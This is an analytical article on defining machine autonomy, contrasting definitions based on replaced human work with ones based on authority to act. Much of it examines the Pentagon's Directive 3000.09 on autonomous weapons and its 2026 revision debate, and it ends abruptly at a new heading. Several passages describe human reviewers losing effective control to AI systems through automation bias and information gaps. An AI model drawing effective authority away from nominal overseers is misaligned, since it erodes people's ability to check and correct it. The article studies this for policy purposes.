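# Defining AI autonomy by the human work replaced or by the authority to act

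## Two meanings of autonomy: doing a person's work and having authority to act

In engineering and law, an autonomous machine operates to some degree without a person, but definitions differ over what it must do alone. A *replacement definition* depends on whether a system does work, such as perceiving or judging, that a person would otherwise do. An *authority definition* depends on which actions or decisions a system may carry out without a person's approval. Software that marks suspected tumours on a scan meets a replacement definition because it does work that a radiologist would otherwise do, but it falls outside an authority definition if a doctor decides what happens next.

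Weapons policy, product-safety law, government purchasing rules and standards for driverless cars all use one kind of definition or the other, and sometimes a mixture. Many define "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision" rather than "autonomy", but their drafters face the same choice.

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US agency's standard on human factors (the study of how people work with machines), defines automation by the human work it replaces. Under its definition, automation is a device or system independently accomplishing a function "that was formerly carried out by a human". The word "formerly" means that a system counts only if people once did its job. A lift counts because attendants once worked the controls, but a computer that routes internet traffic arguably does not, because no clerk ever did that job.

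The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, started from authority instead. *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains* (Casanovas and Noriega, 2026) opens with the board's 2016 definition: autonomy "results from delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which then acts within set boundaries. The board also required *capability*, meaning what a system is able to do, whether or not it is permitted to. An autonomous system must be able to put together and choose among courses of action by itself. If its rules allow no deviation, the board counts it as automated but not autonomous. A very simple program would therefore not qualify, even if it had a great deal of authority.

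In a statute, the word "autonomous" links certain facts about a system to duties such as testing, review or human oversight, much as "owner" links the ways of acquiring a thing, such as purchase or inheritance, to what the owner may then do with it. The condition that creates a duty is its *trigger*. Suppose a law requires anyone who runs an autonomous system to pay for a yearly outside test. Whether a hospital has to pay for a test of its scan reader then depends on which definition of autonomy the law uses.

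In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argues that lawmakers should begin with the risks they want to reduce and define a law's scope by the main causes of those risks. The causes may be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physical interaction with the environment. Schuett objects to the term "artificial intelligence", but the advice also applies to "autonomous". If a system's autonomy triggers a legal duty, the definition of autonomy should cover the systems that can cause the harm the duty is meant to prevent.

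### Ten levels and four stages

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied submersibles with cameras and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. The operator can steer every movement of the arm, or can tell a computer to take a nut off a bolt, watch, and step in if something slips. Sheridan and Verplank set out a scale of ten levels between full human control and full computer control. In the version that later authors usually reprint, it runs roughly as follows:

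1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the alternatives to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
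9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The lower and upper levels of the scale measure different things. From level 1 to level 4, the computer takes over more and more of the thinking but has no power to act. From level 5 upward, the levels differ mainly in how far a person can still prevent an action, or even learn of it. Level 5 has a *human in the loop*, who must approve each action before it takes effect. Level 6 has a *human on the loop*, who watches the system act by itself and can stop it. At levels 7 to 9, a person may still be on the loop, but only if the action is slow enough to interrupt and they learn of it in time.

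An article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary describes a long debate over whether pilots and air traffic controllers should stay in the loop, and argues that the choice is between levels of automation rather than yes or no. When it was published, aircraft had used autopilots and flight management systems for many years, but controllers' workstations were only beginning to get decision aids, at levels 2 to 5. The driving levels, which grade cars from 0 to 5, are a similar kind of scale.

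One number is not enough to describe how automated a system is. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. On a ship, for example, the radar collects echoes, software works out which vessel will pass too close, a person or a machine chooses a turn, and the rudder moves. A shipping company might automate the first two stages almost completely and still leave the choice of turn to the officer on watch.

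Perception involves acquiring and analyzing information, while authority involves selecting a decision and carrying it out. A definition based on replacing human perception and interpretation therefore covers a ship's radar software, but one based on authority does not cover it until the software can turn the ship. The two overlap slightly, though, because if the software discards a faint echo as sea clutter, the officer never gets to decide what to do about the fishing boat that produced it.

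The phrase "work that a person would otherwise do" is also hard to apply because automation, as Parasuraman and colleagues observed, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In a text for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan listed what remains for the human supervisor: planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening when necessary, and learning from experience. Some of that work did not exist before the machine arrived, so a regulator cannot simply subtract the machine's tasks from a fixed list of human ones.

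Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) drew the contrast most clearly, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They distinguished two everyday senses of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when a person can live independently. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as with an autonomous region. An entity can have either without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more than NASA let them, but a sizeable team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine run freely in a situation it can't handle.

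In a 2016 analysis summarised by Casanovas and Noriega, Sartor and Omicini made nearly the same distinction between capacity independence (a system can achieve a task on its own) and organisational independence (someone has entrusted it with doing so). The rovers had the capability but lacked the *permission*, a technical or organisational grant that lets a system take a given action.

Self-sufficiency is close to what a replacement definition measures, but a system can be self-sufficient without replacing anyone. For example, a rover may be able to pick its own route while engineers still pick it. A definition that covers work a system "is able to" do would include this rover, but one limited to work the system "performs" would not.

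Bradshaw and colleagues also criticize single scales of autonomy. In a real mission, several functions run at once, and people and computers may divide each one differently from moment to moment. A machine can also be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness, a combination that a single scale can't represent. Even a thermostat looks autonomous if the task is narrow enough, but not if it is mounted outdoors in Antarctica. These are good reasons to doubt a law that assigns each product one level of autonomy, since the level also depends on the task and the setting.

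### Four everyday systems

Work and authority vary separately, so there are four combinations, and each has a familiar example.

| | A person decides before anything happens | The system acts without a person's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Does perceiving or judging that a person would otherwise do | A scan reader whose findings a doctor decides on | A driverless taxi |
| Does little or no perceiving or judging | A spell-checker that underlines words missing from its dictionary | A fixed rule that suspends a payment when a form is late |

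The taxi and the spell-checker are easy to classify. The scan reader and the payment rule are harder, because a replacement definition covers the scan reader but not the payment rule, and an authority definition does the reverse. Both can do serious harm, since the scan reader can miss a tumour and the payment rule can leave a family without rent money. If the law requires a yearly test of autonomous systems, the hospital pays for it under a replacement definition and the benefits office pays under an authority definition. Like a replacement definition, the Defense Science Board's wording would exempt the benefits office, because a fixed rule permits no deviation.

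Placement in the lower row depends on how much human work a system must replace to count. The payment rule is automation under the FAA's definition because a clerk once compared the dates on forms with a calendar, and the spell-checker might also qualify because it does some of a proofreader's work. Drafters of replacement definitions usually set the threshold by naming particular abilities, such as perception or learning.

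Authority also has unclear boundaries. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, treats authority as specific to each action: a participant may have permission to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign or escalate. Teams can freely delegate routine and reversible actions to the AI, while costly or irreversible ones may need stronger authorisation. On that view, "the taxi has authority" is shorthand, because the taxi may be allowed to change lanes by itself but not to refund a fare.

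### How much a reviewer changes

A simple model shows what is at stake in the column with a person in it:

harmful outcomes = decisions × error rate × (1 − share of errors a person catches)

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, the other 40 cause harm. If they catch 10%, 180 do. With no reviewer, all 200 do.

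An authority definition that exempts any system whose decisions a person must approve would exempt the arrangements with 40 and 180 harms. Only the one with 200 would trigger the duty, even though 180 is close to 200 and four and a half times 40. A replacement definition treats all three arrangements alike, because the machine does the same work in each. This avoids wrongly exempting the arrangement with 180 harms, but it also means an organisation gets no credit for effective review.

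Removing the reviewer does not always make results worse. A reviewed system with 2% errors and an 80% catch rate lets through errors in 0.4% of decisions, so an unreviewed system with an error rate below 0.4% does better. The formula gives only the error rate that an unreviewed system must beat, and whether such a system exists for a given task is an empirical question.

In the model, every uncaught error has the same weight, reviewers never turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the number of decisions is constant. In practice, review limits how many cases an organisation can process. At five minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 cases takes more than 800 hours, so an organisation that drops the review can process far more. It can also keep the review but allow only 30 seconds a case. The review is then formally unchanged, but the catch rate is probably much lower, especially given *automation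 bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

### Formal and effective authority

Reviewers who catch 80% of errors and reviewers who catch 10% both have *formal authority*, meaning that law, contract, doctrine or settings give them the decision. *Effective authority* belongs to whoever's judgment settles the outcome in practice. When reviewers catch only 10% of errors, it lies mostly with the machine.

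The distinction comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who proposes one. They call effective authority "real authority". The superior learns enough to compare the options with probability E, and the subordinate does with probability e. An informed superior picks the project that suits them best. An uninformed superior accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

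In an invented example, the superior is informed 10% of the time and the subordinate 90%. The subordinate's proposal then goes through in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, although the superior could have overruled it every time. Suppose the superior gains 100 from their own favourite project and an average of 60 from the subordinate's favourite. The superior expects 10 from informed choices, and accepting proposals unseen adds 0.81 × 60, or about 49, while refusing them would add nothing. Accepting proposals unseen is therefore sensible for a superior who lacks information, and telling them to be more vigilant does not help much. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent decisions among the conditions that shift effective authority to subordinates, and both are common wherever people review machine output in bulk.

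Aghion and Tirole's model only partly fits a machine subordinate. Their subordinate has private interests and works harder when given more say, which need not be true of an AI that reads scans. The gap in information does carry over. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies it to companies that take advice from language models, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire effective authority even though managers still give final approval.

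Park also considers a third party, the vendor. In experiments with 20 two-option management scenarios, Park compared Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards chosen values. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. A manager who approves such a recommendation may be approving a preference that the vendor built in.

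AI systems may also gain informal authority because users believe, rightly or wrongly, that the system is more competent than they are, according to *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025). *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* says a person's approval counts as a real decision only if they can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation. Explanations and confidence scores alone are not enough, since they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines. A person without those powers may be blamed for an outcome they could not control.

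The best case for a replacement definition starts with perception. If the machine does the perceiving, the person who approves its actions still depends on it for the facts. A company can also escape an authority definition by adding a confirmation button and hiring a few people to press it, even if that only reduces harms from 200 to 180. The work a system does is harder to disguise than who approves its actions. A replacement definition also applies while a system still only gives advice, so testing can happen before anyone gives it permission to act. Early testing matters because permissions can change in an afternoon, while a proper test of a system's perception takes much longer.

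One argument for defining autonomy by authority is that executing an action differs from recommending it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the two as different responsibilities, since permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences and removes a chance to review them beforehand. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that acting on a user's behalf raises questions that concerns about replaced labour do not cover: whether the user authorised the action, set its limits and can revoke it. Even replacement may depend on authority, since *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) holds that the allocation of decision rights determines whether AI augments human judgment or replaces it. An authority definition also covers the crude payment rule, which can stop a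 family's income without perceiving anything. It also identifies someone who can answer for the result, because, as Bradshaw and colleagues insist, only people decide what authority a machine gets. A regulator can ask who granted a permission, have it narrowed to a spending limit or a list of reversible actions, and check in the settings that the limit is there.

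## The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense has defined autonomous weapons by their authority to act since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued Directive 3000.09. The latest published version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) described it as the first major update since the original, while Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023) reported that the core had not changed. A weapon that meets the directive's definition of an "autonomous weapon system" generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts it into use.

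The Pentagon's definition depends on what the operator decides, not on how advanced the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for Congress. The definition does not mention AI. A weapon can qualify even if its electronics are decades old, and a drone does not necessarily qualify because it has the newest image recognition.

### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

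The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone activates it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, and the glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a weapon or the platform that carries it. The 2012 definition used the term "human operator", the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Dropping "human" did not change the meaning, since an operator is a person by definition.

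Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it picks the particular truck or radar that it attacks. This is true even though the person activating it may know a good deal about what it will probably hit, and however carefully a commander chose the time and place of the launch.

The directive classes operator-supervised weapons, which have a human on the loop, as autonomous weapons. Their design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the weapons do not wait for anyone's approval. A weapon falls outside the autonomous category only if a person selects its targets, although summaries of the directive often present supervised weapons as a separate middle level.

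A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may automatically find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target. In terms of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, the machine can acquire the information, analyse it and carry out the action, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

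Suppose a drone searches a road, finds twelve vehicles, marks five as tanks and shows them to its operator, who selects three. The drone then decides which of the three to hit first, picks the moment and flies into that target. Under the Pentagon's definition, this drone is semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if it had chosen the three itself, even though its image recognition and its chance of mistaking a tractor for a tank would be the same. A definition based on the human work replaced would cover the drone in both cases.

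The category also doesn't depend on how the operator chooses targets. An operator who taps every vehicle the drone marks, after a second's glance at a grainy picture, has formal authority over the selection, but effective authority lies largely with the recognition software. The directive addresses this problem with rules on training and screen design. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and must clearly show which actions are theirs and which the system will perform.

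Homing missiles are the most borderline weapons in the semi-autonomous category. Some lock on only after launch. A crew fires at a ship beyond the horizon, and minutes later the missile switches on its seeker and attacks what it finds. By then another vessel may have sailed into the seeker's field of view. The missile may be unable to tell the two ships apart, and nobody is there to choose between them. These "fire and forget" weapons still count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the probability that the seeker will find only what the operator selected.

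An operator may also select a "specific target group" instead of a single object. The group has to be discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class or type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An operator who orders a weapon to attack "those eight tanks by the bridge" has selected a target group, while one who orders it to attack "any tank of that model" has left the selection to the weapon.

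### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central design requirement is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow the people in charge of them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls the term flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan cites a 2016 statement in which US diplomats at the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate.

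A person can exercise judgment over the use of force without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. For example, a commander might send a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it) over an empty stretch of desert for two hours to attack any radar there. In doing so, the commander judges the place, the time and the kind of target. The same order near a civilian airport, which has its own radars, would need much more human attention to count as appropriate.

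Other clauses in the directive make the requirement for human judgment more specific. A weapon must finish its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Testers can check whether a weapon does that, but they have no similar way to check whether its operators exercise enough judgment, because the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't list the facts an operator must see. Leaving these details out lets one rule cover both a ship's gun that has a few seconds to react and a drone that circles for hours, but it also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

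The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop. It defines weapons that select and engage targets with nobody in the loop, and sets out how to get them approved. Public descriptions often make the policy sound stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The Congressional Research Service notes that, "contrary to a number of news reports", US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

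### What the label triggers

The armed services must test the hardware and software of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test them again after changes. Both kinds also need a legal review, operator training, and protection against tampering and hacking. Classifying a weapon as autonomous mainly adds the senior review.

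Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and limits the probability and consequences of failure. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.

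The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. By then, tests must have shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's environment, data or use that could make it fail.

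An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or the enemy countermeasures it must face change substantially. For example, a software update that turned an approved anti-radar drone into an anti-vehicle drone would require both reviews.

Four uses need no senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
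2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does.

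The second exemption covers, for example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The exemption is practical because a crew may have only seconds to respond, and the target is normally a missile with nobody inside. But these weapons also give a supervisor the least time to notice a mistake. If the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, the operator may have only a second or two to stop it. The exemption therefore depends much more on what the target is than on how well a person can supervise the weapon.

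The armed services submit weapons for review, and Pentagon purchasing rules must require a written record whenever someone determines that a weapon's use is exempt. A working group of officials from across the department advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. A service can therefore classify a borderline drone as semi-autonomous and avoid review by the three senior officials, possibly without anyone outside the programme having considered the classification.

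For major programmes, formal development starts at a set milestone after earlier technical work, so a laboratory can build and test an autonomous prototype before the first review. The directive also excludes tests, exercises and experiments from "fielding". But once the military makes a prototype available for operational use, the second review applies, even if the weapon was bought informally.

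In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any official who conducts it. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. As worded, the waiver covers the approvals and their checks but not the separate rules on testing and human judgment. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires that Congress be notified of each waiver, in a section titled *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. An earlier act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

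The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance or systems that are not weapon systems. Some of the exclusions are easy to explain. For example, an operator who steers a missile along a laser beam is making the choice the directive is meant to leave to a person. The exclusion of mines is odder, because a mine explodes under whatever vehicle passes over it without further intervention by anyone.

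The exclusion of cyber capabilities matters more as software gets better at acting alone. A program that selected its own targets and cut off a hospital's power would have as much authority as an autonomous drone and might kill more people, but it would need no review under this directive. The exclusions for unarmed platforms and for systems that are not weapons leave out much of the machine perception used in modern war. The directive doesn't cover a reconnaissance drone that finds a convoy or, on the usual reading, targeting software such as the Pentagon's Maven. Other rules may apply to such systems, but the three officials don't review them before operators rely on them.

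Schuett recommends that a rule's scope follow the main causes of the risk, and the directive does this only in part. It addresses the harm of "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The possible causes in its glossary include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys. All of these can affect semi-autonomous weapons, which is a good reason to test them as well as autonomous ones. Senior review makes sense as an additional requirement for weapons that can repeat an error from target to target before anyone can notice it.

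### Weapons near the line

The Israeli Harpy shows how little intelligence an autonomous weapon needs. This drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Its operators choose the kind of target, radar emitters, and the drone finds the individual emitter. A replacement definition with a high threshold, such as the ability to learn or to interpret images, could exclude the Harpy.

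Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones raise the opposite problem, because they can reportedly do more than their operators let them. With the company's Lattice software, they can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But in a 2023 interview that Tan cites, the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack once the drone has identified a potential target, and a drone used that way is semi-autonomous.

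The directive's wording allows both answers. It defines a weapon as autonomous by its capability, if it "can" select and engage targets, and as semi-autonomous by its purpose, if it is "intended" to engage only targets an operator selects. An Altius whose operators always make the final decision could fit both definitions. The review rules mostly go by intention. A weapon with an autonomous mode can go without senior review only if nobody intends to use that mode, or if the use is exempt for another reason. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in ways that go beyond the exempt uses.

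The Pentagon's definition is workable as long as a weapon's permissions are hard to change. If the autonomous mode needs new hardware, a commander can't switch it on during a battle. If it needs only a different setting, keeping the final decision with the operator depends on discipline, and the pressure to give that up will be greatest when jamming cuts the radio link and the drone would otherwise be useless. Senior officials could review such weapons based on what they can do and record the limits on their use. This would require more reviews, including many for weapons that never operate alone.

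The dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is about what happened. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between the operator and the drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had selected its own targets. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator fully performs its precision strikes. An operator could have selected the target before the connection was lost, so the missing connection does not settle the question. To determine whether the attack was autonomous, investigators would need records of who or what chose each target, which they are unlikely to recover from wreckage.

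The evidence on newer drones is uncertain too. Tan cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that Russia deployed the V2U, an autonomous loitering munition, in February 2025, and reports that it can use AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone and that Russia has come closest, yet it also calls the V2U "fully autonomous". The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 are easier to classify. They could correct their course after losing the signal, and could identify and prioritise targets, but they fit the semi-autonomous category because operators selected the final target groups on their screens.

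In Tan's most difficult case, a hypothetical one, aerial reconnaissance detects a particular formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it. The formation appears to be a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. But the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the difficulty is whether the swarm may search for them one by one.

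At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in any direction during the 20 minutes before the launch. The selected tanks could then be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which might also contain tanks that nobody selected. The circle grows while the drones are in the air. The drones can still attack the tanks the operator chose if reconnaissance has tracked each one continuously. But if they look for anything in the circle that resembles a tank, they are searching for a general class of target, which the directive explicitly says is not a specific target group. Tan writes that this search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

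The rule on time and area helps here because it also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. A swarm that can no longer carry out the attack as intended must stop or request instructions from the operator. Under heavy jamming it can't reach the operator, so it would have to stop. But the rule doesn't specify how precise the original intention had to be. If a commander says afterwards that the target was "the tanks in that area", that description falls between a formation and a class, and the glossary gives no maximum area, time or number of vehicles.

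### The order to update the directive

The definition became a political issue in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A public conflict followed with Anthropic, which refused to drop its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

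The memorandum does not define autonomy or prescribe new wording. Under its terms, the update should account for rapid changes in AI, and the systems the military adopts must respect the chain of command. They must also be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop could satisfy that requirement, so the memorandum does not clearly indicate whether the president wanted to move the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

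A week later Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, especially one that shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). According to his office, he asked the department six questions, including how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on US troops and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces.

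The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 definition remains the latest public one. If the department changes the directive, the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days and explain why. Meanwhile, it is preparing to use far more uncrewed weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability. With more weapons close to the boundary of the definition, the department would have to decide more often which ones need senior review.

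### Proposals for a new definition

Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover software. They note that a single small attack drone in Ukraine or Russia typically needs three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. As drones multiply, armies will need software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs hundreds or thousands of weapons at once. If that software decides what to strike, a review of each drone on its own would miss the software that makes the decision. Their definition would therefore include any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

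This is consistent with an authority definition, since the physical location of the decision should not affect who made it. The present text arguably does part of this already, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, personnel and means of delivery. Software that steers a single type of drone might count as related equipment. The new wording would help most with a program that gives orders to drones, ships and artillery from several manufacturers, which is harder to treat as part of any one weapon.

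How much the proposed definition would cover is less clear. Bondar and Mande write that the directive would then apply to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which is much broader than their own definition. A program that sorts intelligence reports can lead to a kill, but it falls outside the definition because it doesn't engage targets. Software that proposes targets for a person to approve is also excluded, because a person intervenes before each strike. The proposal would extend the directive to software that gives attack orders by itself, which Bondar and Mande expect soon, but not to most of the software that advises people today.

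Bondar and Mande want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, in its own training exercises, and they see the wider definition as part of building the new software into the force. Their proposal is therefore not mainly an argument for restraint. Senior review could slow that work, because every substantial change to an approved system's algorithms or targets needs two new approvals, and software that commands many kinds of weapons would often change in these ways.

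Tan, in Just Security, argues for clarifying the existing definitions rather than replacing them. Tan proposes specifying how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, with guidance for cases such as the scattered tanks, and explaining where AI agents belong when they draft plans, propose courses of action or carry out several steps for a commander. Like Bondar and Mande, Tan expects autonomy to move from single weapons to networks of connected ones, so they disagree more about the solution than the problem. Clearer limits on target groups would be the quickest improvement, because they would settle real cases without changing which officials review what. The Pentagon would still have to choose between capability and intention to settle the Altius problem.

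Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, defended the existing text in the interview with NOTUS. The drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies, and Horowitz was not especially worried about the coming revision because he trusted the military to want weapons that work reliably. The definition's history supports the point about adaptability, since it names no technology and so applies equally to a radar-hunting drone from the 1990s and to one that recognises vehicles with AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, was more pessimistic and told the outlet that a new policy can be out of date in six months. That is more likely to happen to rules on testing particular kinds of AI than to a rule about who selects the target. The definition is less adaptable when a command network selects the target instead of the weapon.

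Horowitz did see a role for Congress in writing the human decision to use force into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed something similar in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, end an attack and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its target selection. Another provision would set up a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but would not ban its use in nuclear targeting.

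The draft still doesn't specify how much judgment is enough, as NOTUS observed, but it adds equipment and evidence. A record of how a weapon selected its target would be the best way to resolve a dispute like the one over the Kargu-2, and data on near misses would show whether supervisors catch mistakes. However, the office that would oversee testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. A separate bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, copies the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system almost word for word. If the bill passes, the Pentagon could not change the definition in that law by revising its directive.

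The House version of the defence bill is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, instructing it to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. The House passed it on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version for the same reason the week before. In that vote, on 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 in favour of taking up the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), short of the 60 votes needed. By mid-September, the two chambers were about to start negotiating a joint text, possibly using the committee's draft in place of a Senate-passed bill, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending and conduct. No final act appears to have followed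 by early December, so the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons are still a proposal.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, but they have not agreed on a definition. The experts' working text from late 2024 described a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening in those tasks. Because it includes components beyond the weapon, it fits the software that Bondar and Mande want to cover. The phrase "identify or select" could also include a homing missile that recognises its target after launch, which the Pentagon treats as semi-autonomous. The UN wording is narrower than the Pentagon's directive in that it concerns lethal systems, while the directive also covers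 non-lethal force. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban, while the United States has argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

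## Software that finds targets while a person approves the strike

A program that proposes targets for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, no matter how much of the preparation it does. The US military relied on one such program, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Journalists have reported that Israel used another, Lavender, to list suspected militants in Gaza. Critics of both systems argue that people now approve targets without really deciding anything.

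### From sensor data to a strike

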